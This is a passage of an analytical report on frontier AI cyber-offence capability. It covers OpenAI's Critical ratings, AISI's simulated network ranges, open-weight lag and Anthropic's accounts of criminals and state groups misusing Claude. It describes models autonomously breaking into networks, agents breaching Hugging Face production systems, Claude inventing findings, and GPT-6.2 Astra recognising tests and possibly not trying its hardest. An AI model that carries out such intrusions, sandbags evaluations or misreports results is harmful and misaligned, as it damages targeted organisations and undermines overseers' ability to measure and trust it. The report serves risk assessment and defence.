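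Better evidence on industrial systems came in November, two months after the rating. Dragos, a company that protects such systems, put an OpenAI model on a mock power-plant network. The model found two zero-days in software for managing the devices that protect power lines, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). The test used a version of the model with fewer restrictions on cyber work.

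In September, the case was weaker for the other route to Critical, which requires a model to carry out "novel strategies" against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. The browser attack started from only a goal, but it was just one part of an operation, because an attacker would also have to get someone to open the file and then avoid detection. Irregular tested longer operations with CyScenarioBench. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios and Sol in six, with average success rates of 59 percent and 27 percent. Astra was much more reliable, but Sol could already complete many of these operations, so the results are not quite evidence of "novel strategies".

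Astra was also no better than Sol at evading defences, scoring 52 percent to Sol's 51 percent on Irregular's short tests. Evidence from a larger simulated operation came only in December, when Astra completed the hardest network the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had yet built, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

### Were there enough targets?

One objection is that one browser and one operating system are not many targets. Its strength depends on what counts as a target. If only hardened targets count, OpenAI had reported two and Irregular none. If any widely used software counts, the total also includes the database program, the phone, a cloud database that Irregular's tests exposed, and at least nine pieces of software from Sandbox Bench, which could reasonably be called many. But OpenAI says its own security doesn't depend on the software in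 Sandbox Bench, so that software is an odd example of a critical system.

OpenAI also ran most of the tests itself. It chose the targets for its experts, built the newer set of V8 flaws and wrote Sandbox Bench. On SEC-bench Pro, a public benchmark for finding flaws, it judged the standard grader unreliable and had another AI agent help with the grading. It withheld the names of the browser and operating system so that attackers couldn't use the flaws before the maintainers repaired them. Each decision has a sensible explanation, but together they prevent outsiders from repeating the most important tests. The outside test is also the one in which the model had no success against fully hardened targets.

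OpenAI's interests could bias its judgement in either direction. A Critical rating obliges the company to delay and restrict a product, but security teams may also take the rating as a sign that the product is unusually powerful.

The counterargument is that a safety threshold should take effect early. The safeguards for Critical apply during development. If OpenAI had waited until Astra had broken into dozens of hardened systems, its staff would already have been using a dangerous model for months with weaker protection. The September results were also a lower bound on what Astra could do.

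Some evidence for that last point came on 5 November, when OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a version of Astra with extra security training, which OpenAI also rated Critical. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. It scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, about six points above Astra's launch score. The flaws were in only two pieces of software, so they add little evidence that the model can exploit "many" systems, and people directed the work. But someone who stole Astra's parameters could also train it further, so OpenAI had good reason not to treat the September results as the limit of what Astra could do.

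The reply is a good argument for safeguards, but OpenAI had already begun to apply them on 7 August, when it merely couldn't rule out Critical. It had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and started monitoring all of the model's tool use. In September OpenAI made a stronger claim, and caution alone can't support it.

The published evidence shows that Astra could find and exploit zero-days in important software with very little human help, and Sol was much worse at this wherever OpenAI or Irregular compared them. It is less clear whether the systems were numerous and hardened enough to meet the written definition. OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable, but an evaluator who read "many hardened" strictly could have stayed at "cannot rule out" on the same results.

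An early critical rating also has a drawback. OpenAI expected its safeguards to slow or block some of the work of people who repair zero-days, who are among those who most need a model that finds them.

### Who could use Astra

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, at first to selected organisations, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had "ever broadly deployed". The two descriptions are consistent because OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities more tightly than the model itself.

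At launch, the ordinary version could help with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but blocked requests to create exploits. A small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this to approved defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. The results on the newer V8 flaws come from a version with that approved access, so an ordinary user shouldn't expect the same help.

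In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and Sol refused 59 percent. Separate programs that monitor conversations would stop some of the requests Astra didn't refuse, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

GPT-6 Cyber had a much narrower release, to selected customers in a separate programme called Daybreak Red.

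### GPT-6.2 and a level with nothing above it

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cyber. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had a success rate of 53.5 percent on the V8 and Chrome flaws from June to August, compared with 50.5 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

The result for Sol may be more important. In September, OpenAI had found this level of ability only in its most expensive model. Eleven weeks later, Sol did better on the same test, and its tokens cost a fifth as much. Part of the gain could come from training data, if the new models' data ran late enough to include discussion of flaws from the summer. The same problem led OpenAI to replace the original ExploitBench.

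Irregular's results, by contrast, showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz reads them in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. GPT-6.2 Astra did find new zero-days, including one that let a malicious app read private data on a popular type of phone, and Mowshowitz's overall impression is that the model improved moderately. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes a lack of improvement harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may not try its hardest.

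OpenAI tightened the default limits on cyber help for both models and planned to relax them only for customers with separate Daybreak Red approval. As a result, the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. While the limits work, an attacker with an ordinary account gets much less help than an approved defender, so PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* goes too far in concluding that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. But the rules were easier to get around in early versions of both models than in GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had to adjust the new models' refusals before release.

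Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI has no level above Critical. GPT-6 Astra was rated higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, but a stronger successor could not be rated higher than Astra. To reflect the next large gain in its ratings, OpenAI would need a further threshold, perhaps one that requires success against fully hardened targets.

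## Simulated network attacks by the UK AI Security Institute

On 1 December 2026, two weeks after OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that this model and GPT-6 Astra had both broken through a simulated company network with modern defences. OpenAI's own tests had mostly targeted single pieces of software, such as a browser. After taking control of one computer, someone attacking a company has to work out what else is on the network, collect passwords and move from machine to machine until they reach one that holds something valuable. AISI uses simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to measure whether models can do all this alone.

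### How a range works

AISI's experts build a range from virtual computers, the services that run on them and a set of security flaws. In the older ranges, the flaws form a chain in which each step gives the attacker something the next step requires. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack. AISI counts the steps the model completes before it reaches the end or uses up its token allowance. AISI typically repeats the exercise 5 to 15 times because the same model can take a different route each time.

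Counting steps gives a model credit for partial progress, which a pass-or-fail score would hide. But the count can make a model look weaker than it is. A model that gets stuck on step 12 of 32 scores 11, even if it could have done the other 20 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that the count can't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or was unable to keep a long plan going.

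### The Last Ones

The first of the three ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the May results for a later version of the model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table also includes the second range, Cooling Tower.

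| Model | The Last Ones: complete attacks | The Last Ones: average steps | Cooling Tower: complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | None |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | | 3 of 10 |

Most of the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 in the April averages comes from the three runs in which Mythos Preview completed the attack. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. The three complete attacks account for 96 of these, so the other seven runs averaged only about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's 16. This would make sense if one or two steps in the middle of the chain are especially hard and the later ones are easier, though the averages alone aren't enough to prove it.

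If so, an expert who took over at the hard step might have got much further with Opus 4.6 than its score suggests, but AISI tested the models without human help.

From the April result, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to the network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The range had no defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A real network may lock out an intruder after five wrong passwords.

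### What more tokens bought

AISI let the newer models use up to 100 million tokens per run, which cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. It found that models got further with more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs with this limit, so an attacker who paid for more tokens might do better.

The Decoder reports that GPT-4o, one of the oldest models, levelled off early, while Mythos Preview and a cyber version of GPT-5.5 improved steeply beyond 1 million tokens. Stopping every run at 1 million tokens would have hidden most of the difference between old and new models.

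AISI stopped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million tokens, a tenth of what the newer models could use. GPT-4o had made so little progress by then that more tokens would probably not have helped much, but AISI did not test this.

Opus 4.6 is a more useful case, because it was only a few months older than Mythos Preview and AISI gave both models ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Opus 4.6 kept improving with larger budgets, so its average of 16 steps is also a lower bound. There is less evidence for the models between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6. For Claude Opus 4.5, for example, AISI's average covers 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 beyond that point, so any change after it could partly come from which runs AISI continued.

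More tokens help only if the model can eventually get past the step where it is stuck. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, progressed about as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A model that keeps repeating the same few failed ideas will make very little progress with the second 50 million tokens.

### Cooling Tower and the second Mythos Preview

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs power stations and factories. It has only seven steps, but no model completed it until a month after one first completed The Last Ones, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

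In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network that an attacker has to cross first. Because it never reached the industrial equipment, its failure provided no evidence about its ability to attack such equipment.

In May, Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) explains that AISI had tested a later checkpoint, a saved state of the same underlying model after further development. AISI concluded that estimates of what a model can do may change considerably without a new release.

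In April it was fair to say that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, but in May another version could. Anyone comparing model generations therefore has to specify an older model's version as well as its name. A company that reassesses its risks only when a developer announces a new model could also miss a gain of this size.

The later version completed the full attack on The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, up from 3 of 10, but this improvement is weaker evidence because chance could easily produce that gap in so few runs.

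### Zero Energy

Neither range tested whether a model could deal with serious defences. PACEbench, a cyber benchmark published in October 2025, found that no model it tested could bypass such defences. After the Mythos Preview results, AISI planned harder ranges with software that detects intruders and a team that responds to them in real time. Zero Energy, which AISI used for the results of 1 December, has defensive software but no response team.

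The range reproduces the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a US security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber-defence agency, helped to review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* describes three separately administered parts: one for the offices, one for managing the computers and one for research. An intruder who controls the office computers therefore doesn't automatically control the research ones. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and each computer runs software that blocks malicious programs.

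Zero Energy also has no planted route to the goal, unlike The Last Ones, where the designers built a solution into every step. AISI's experts knew of no complete route, and the NCSC's reviewers found none, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. A model therefore has to discover whether a route exists, which is closer to a real attacker's position.

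Under this design, if every model had failed, AISI could not have ruled out that the network had no way in. The two Astra models succeeded, which showed that a way in existed and makes GPT-5.6 Sol's failure more informative.

Each model started on a virtual machine connected to the network, with common hacking tools but no login details and no internet access. AISI told it the goal but gave no hints. The model had to recover a scrambled form of the password for the main administrator account in the research part of the network. An attacker can use this scrambled password as a credential to control the Windows computers there. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that a model succeeded only if it recovered the correct credential.

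| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed, and one cut short | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A technical fault unrelated to the test cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. If that run is counted as a failure, the model's success rate is 92 percent.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra buca una rete protetta in 5 ore* puts the longest at nearly 59 hours. The $50 covers only the tokens, at OpenAI's prices of 17 November, and not the computers that hosted the network or the system that monitored the models.

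The two Astras have indistinguishable success rates, so Zero Energy was saturated the first time AISI used it. They do differ in how long they take, which could matter a lot on a defended network. As an invented example, suppose a security team has a 5 percent chance of noticing the intruder in any given hour. An attack lasting 42.6 hours would go unnoticed about 11 percent of the time (0.95⁴²·⁶ ≈ 0.11), and one lasting 15.4 hours about 45 percent of the time. This assumes both models are equally noisy, but the faster one may well be noisier. The lower cost probably matters less, because $429 is already very little for a group that hopes to extort a company.

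The Astras also didn't succeed simply because AISI let them use more tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, while Opus 4.6 never finished the much easier Last Ones in ten runs with up to 100 million tokens each.

### Original research by the models

AISI was struck by the Astras' methods as well as their success rate. When an attempt failed, the models formed hypotheses about why, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different computers. They also built or repaired tools and used knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and takes it as a sign that the models can solve unfamiliar problems on their own.

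Some of the contrast may come from differences between the ranges. A model has little need to do original research when the designers have left a known kind of flaw in the range, so AISI could have missed the ability to do such research in an older model that it tested only on The Last Ones. Sol is the exception, because AISI also tested it on Zero Energy and it didn't get through.

This evidence is relevant to the "novel strategies" route to OpenAI's Critical level, for which the case was weaker in September. The Astras had only a goal, the network was hardened, and AISI considers their research original. It is less clear that the attack was "end-to-end", as the definition requires. The models started with a connection to the network, and the test ended when they had the credential, so AISI didn't check whether they could steal data or damage anything. AISI says the results support OpenAI's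 rating, and they support it better than a test on a single browser does.

As of September, Irregular had seen no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened target, possibly because its tests had no internet access. The model succeeded on Zero Energy without internet access, so the lack of access can't be a general barrier. Irregular might not consider Zero Energy "fully hardened", though, because AISI had to switch off some protections.

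### What Sol's failure leaves open

Sol came out in July, two months before GPT-6 Astra, and their results differ greatly. But Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that AISI cautioned that Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup. If Sol had 12 attempts, like each of the Astras, its failures would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 22 percent.

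A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show how close Sol came to passing. AISI did not measure how much any of the models could help a human attacker.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* concludes that the Astras are far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That is probably true, given how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, but AISI had tested only OpenAI's models on the new range and planned to test other companies' models later. A later version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower a month after an earlier one failed, so it would be unwise to assume how Anthropic's newer models will do.

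### The router error and other gaps in the defences

AISI misconfigured the network's router, and its reviewers missed the error. This let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into any computer exposed to the outside, though they still had no passwords. The test therefore measured how well a model can continue an intrusion that has already begun, which AISI calls "assumed compromise" (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*).

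The error weakens the claim that the models defeated the network as designed, because they skipped the outer defences and nobody knows how often they would have got past them. It doesn't explain why the Astras succeeded and Sol failed, since it helped all three. The next version will correct the error and test models from two starting points, one outside the network and one inside.

It also makes AISI's surprise slightly weaker evidence of rapid progress. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But it made that forecast for the network it thought it had built, which was harder than the one the models attacked. Still, AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout 2026 and progress had kept exceeding them, so the router probably doesn't fully explain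 the surprise.

The mistake made the test more realistic in one respect. Real networks have many configuration errors that nobody has noticed, and an attacker who can find them doesn't need a planted flaw.

Several other conditions made the attack easier:

- AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that limit ordinary users.
- The network had automated protection but nobody, human or AI, to investigate alerts and shut the intruder out.
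- Windows protections that isolate stored credentials were off, because they didn't work well inside the simulation. This could matter in a test whose goal was a credential, though it may have affected only some of the steps.
- The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The effect of the network's size and simplicity is harder to judge. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage logins. A larger network would take longer to explore. But this one had no real users who might click on the wrong link and no old servers that nobody had updated for years, so the Astras lacked some of the easiest ways into a real company.

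### A floor, and what it is a floor for

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. It argues that better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results, and that the models' new behaviour suggests they can do more than the test showed.

This is right as a statement about the models, since any single round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on their capabilities. Both Astras also succeeded in every completed run, so the range was too easy to show where they would start to fail.

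The models would probably succeed less often against a well-run organisation than they did in AISI's simulations, because a working router, a full set of Windows protections and an alert security team would all lower their success rate. The rate in the simulations is therefore not a minimum for attacks on real companies, even though the models can probably do more than AISI saw.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

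The NCSC responded on the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, argues that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation. He also says the result is not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today" and provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

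Haigh nevertheless thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. He bases this on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Some live networks are less secure than the Zero Energy simulation, so a model that can defeat the simulation may face easier targets in practice.

The caution and the warning are compatible because an attacker can try many targets. Suppose a model could break into only 5 of every 100 companies. It would be very unreliable against any particular company, but if each attempt cost $168, as in the median run on Zero Energy, an attacker could try all 100 for $16,800 and expect five successes. The 5 percent is invented, and attempts on real networks could cost much more, but the example shows why defenders can't take much comfort from a low success rate.

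Detection is the main factor that could change this calculation. Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if someone reacts in time, so he recommends monitoring systems continuously and repairing exposed ones within hours instead of days. He also advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He acknowledges that none of the defensive measures is new. The test gives no reason to think that they have stopped working, but it does suggest that organisations have less time to put them in place.

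### How fast solvable tasks are getting longer

AISI also uses a set of narrower tasks to estimate how quickly models are improving. Each tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does. According to an article reposted on longform.social, AISI first measures or estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It then estimates the longest task, in human hours, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time.

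A horizon of four hours therefore describes a task's difficulty, measured by how long a human would need. The model might finish the same task in ten minutes. The 80 percent standard is fairly strict. The later version of Mythos Preview would have fallen short of it on The Last Ones, which would take a human an estimated 20 hours and which the model completed 60 percent of the time.

If the length of solvable tasks doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of

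2^(*t*/*d*)

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time *d* at 8 months. By February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, a doubling time of 8 months multiplies task length by 2.8, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by 5.9. Such a large revision within three months is a reason not to extrapolate the figure very far.

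METR estimates that the doubling time for software engineering has been about 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's February figure. The two figures should be similar if models improve at hacking mainly because they get better at programming and at working for long periods, as Anthropic believes happened with Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above both of AISI's trends, and the institute said it was unclear whether this marked a new, faster trend. The two results could reflect either a faster pace of progress or a single jump. Suppose the 4.7-month trend predicted a task length of 4 hours and a new model reached 12. The model would be about seven months ahead of the trend. Later models would keep that same lead if they improved at the old pace, but the lead would keep growing if the pace had increased.

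In December, AISI said there was no evidence that the acceleration would slow down. Zero Energy broadly supports this, since no publicly released model had completed even The Last Ones before April. But the progress is hard to quantify because no expert knew a complete route through Zero Energy beforehand, so there was no human solution to time.

The trend also explains why AISI has trouble keeping its tests hard enough. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the tasks models can do about doubled in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. A range that is just beyond the best models when work on it starts will probably be within their reach when it is finished, and AISI warns that new ranges could become too easy even before then. Building ranges much harder than current models can manage would help, but if a range has no planted route, evaluators could not know whether it can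 be solved until some model succeeds.

### How far behind open-weight models are

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra depend on its control of the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control, and others can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Defenders therefore have until open-weight models match the most capable closed models to prepare.

AISI estimates this delay by finding a closed model that performs about as well as the open one and comparing their release dates. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which puts it four months behind. On the cyber ranges it got about as far as Opus 4.5 (November 2025), which puts it just under seven months behind. Similar tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 found lags of 6 to 10 months, so the gap appears to have narrowed.

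The lag of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the comparison. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks. But on The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier in cyber, so its lag on long attacks must have been more than seven months. AISI has fewer cyber ranges than narrow tasks and treats the ranges as weaker evidence, but they are closer to what an attacker would want the model for.

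AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag. An attacker who has an open-weight model's parameters could also train it further on hacking, which the tests didn't cover.

A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Someone could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs won't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time, but the lower price could make a big difference for easier work. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. An attacker with many weak targets might reasonably prefer the older level of ability at that price.

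AISI planned to run the same tests next on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, once Moonshot released the model's parameters, which it had announced for the end of July 2026. On 23 July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published their first results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench. That benchmark tests whether models can exploit known flaws, which is only one part of an attack on a network, and GLM-5.2's results show that an open-weight model can be closer to the frontier on separate skills than on a long operation.

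Haigh put the lag at 4 to 6 months, applied it to Zero Energy, and concluded that open-weight models will probably match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. With AISI's figures of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would arrive between January and April 2027, and one of GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June.

Those dates are less certain than they look. The open-weight models in AISI's comparison had caught up with closed models released no later than February 2026, before the jump that began with Mythos Preview. AISI says its result does not predict whether open-weight developers can repeat that jump. If they can't do it as quickly, defenders will have longer than Haigh expects. But an organisation that takes a year to replace its old systems would have to start now either way.

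## What AI-assisted attacks on real organisations show

AISI's companies were simulated, but the abilities seen in tests can also work against real systems. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When criminals and spies use a model, though, outsiders rarely learn which version it was. The most detailed accounts of such attacks come from Anthropic, whose models the attackers misused.

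### Extortion with a coding agent

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, to steal data and threaten to publish it. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal demanded ransoms of between $75,000 and $500,000, and occasionally more.

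Claude did much of the hands-on work. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, helped collect passwords, disguised malicious programs and sorted the stolen files. It also used victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal wrote standing instructions on preferred methods and picked victims opportunistically from the scan results.

Anthropic's accounts differ on how much people directed the campaign. In August it wrote that Claude Code made tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take. Three months later, when it wanted to show how much further another attacker had gone, it described the same campaign as one that people had very much directed. Both accounts may be partly true, but whether the campaign counts as "AI-run" depends on which details one emphasises. Anthropic also doesn't say how many organisations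 the criminal tried to enter, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the 17 it reported.

### GTG-1002

The other attacker was a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and considers Chinese and state-sponsored. It used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) confirms "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to six, the group got into 10 to 20 percent of its targets.

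People chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small tasks for many copies of Claude. The copies scouted networks, found and exploited flaws, tested stolen passwords and judged which data was valuable. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to steal.

Anthropic estimates from the speed and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but it doesn't define a unit of work. In one of its illustrations, Claude works for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes, which would put the person's share of the time at 3 or 4 percent. Those minutes included the decision to attack, so neither percentage measures how much the operation depended on people.

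The estimate is more useful as a guide to scale. If a model takes over a share *s* of the work, and people's time is what limits the operation, the same team can handle up to

1 / (1 − *s*)

times as many targets. That is five times as many at 80 percent and ten times as many at 90 percent.

The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. If Claude did 90 percent of the work, and checking took 10 percent as much effort as the whole job had taken before, the gain would fall from ten times to five. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

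Anthropic doesn't say which version of Claude either attacker used, but both campaigns took place months before it released Opus 4.6. Even Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts to complete the simulated attack on AISI's weakly defended network. A model that fails a simulated attack can therefore still be useful to a real attacker, who can help it with a difficult step or switch to an easier target.

Models that Anthropic has since replaced were good enough for some real intrusions. But they may well have been close to the frontier in 2025, so the two campaigns don't show that a model from 2024 would have been enough. Woodward and Rogoyski write that, until 2025, people who misused language models mostly wanted help with tasks such as writing phishing messages and malware. The change could have come from better models or from tools like Claude Code that let a model act on its own answers.

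### Doubts about the espionage case

One criticism of the GTG-1002 case is that the attack was technically ordinary. The tools were mostly open-source, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that independent analysts saw the novelty in the orchestration and volume. Anthropic agrees that the tools were ordinary and takes this as a warning, because other groups can get them too. That seems right, but the use of ordinary tools also makes GTG-1002 poor evidence that Claude gave a state-sponsored group any technique it lacked.

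The *November cyber roundup* from ICAEW, the British accountancy body, cites a Google paper which found that AI attack tools at the time were still being tested and were not very successful. This is consistent with Anthropic's account, in which most of the 30 targets apparently kept the attackers out.

The lack of independent evidence is a bigger problem. Anthropic could see what the group asked Claude to do, but not what it did with any other models. It named no victims and published no technical traces that other security teams could look for in their own records. Outsiders therefore cannot check its figure of 80 to 90 percent.

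Anthropic was more open in September 2026, when it published technical traces for several newer cases. Two months earlier, Microsoft had described the method used in one of them, an attack on hotel guests' devices. Microsoft's account is good evidence that the attack happened, but it doesn't corroborate what Claude contributed.

### Which models attackers used in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in every cyber case used models from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models.

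The table shows the cases for which Anthropic gives the clearest numbers, along with the two from 2025.

| Attacker | Model | Organisations targeted | Organisations breached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortionist, 2025 | Claude, version not given | Not given | At least 17 "potentially" affected |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude, version not given | About 30 | "A handful" |
| French-speaking hacktivist, spring 2026 | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | 42 | At least 14 |
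| Russian-speaking spies, 2026 report | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | More than 20 | Email taken from at least 8 |
| Chinese-speaking group, 2026 report | Haiku, Sonnet or Opus | About 50 | At least two companies, plus citizens' records from a government agency |

The hacktivist is the most striking case, because one person got into a third of the 42 organisations. The hacktivist also used Claude to develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and the exploit worked on at least four sites. The Chinese-speaking group set up a system that searched for flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group used its own lab to confirm several other unknown flaws in a major security product.

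Anthropic nevertheless calls the attacks "familiar", since most involved stolen passwords, phishing or unpatched systems. That description is consistent with the two cases, because an attacker can use a new flaw in a familiar way. But the cases show that attackers could find new flaws without Mythos, as Anthropic's own researchers had with Opus 4.6. The attackers' own skills may have mattered too, since two members of the Chinese-speaking group were students of computing and communications, and one of them had interned at a security company.

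Attackers may have had a use for the newest models but little chance to use them. Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, near the end of the period, and Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected users. Woodward and Rogoyski say a US export order that month led the company to withdraw its two most advanced models from everyone. Anthropic suggests that safeguards may also have kept attackers away. "Opus" could also mean any of several generations, including Opus 5 from late July, although the hacktivist's spring campaign must have involved an earlier one.

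A Russian-speaking criminal targeted about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The attempts suggest that attackers see value in newer models, but they don't prove that this one would have helped much, since criminals also resell access.

Even the attacker may not know which model they are using. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model.

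### Counting misuse

Individual cases can't show how common misuse is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second.

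Better detection may explain part of this rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. To explain all of it, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching the riskier accounts, relative to the others. That would be a large improvement, but it is possible because the company was building detectors specifically for these users.

The score measures how worrying an account looks, not whether its attacks succeeded. The analysis found only a weak correlation (0.28) between attackers' technical skill and the rest of the score. This suggests that unskilled people ask for dangerous help and get some of it, but it doesn't show that they break into as many organisations as experts do.

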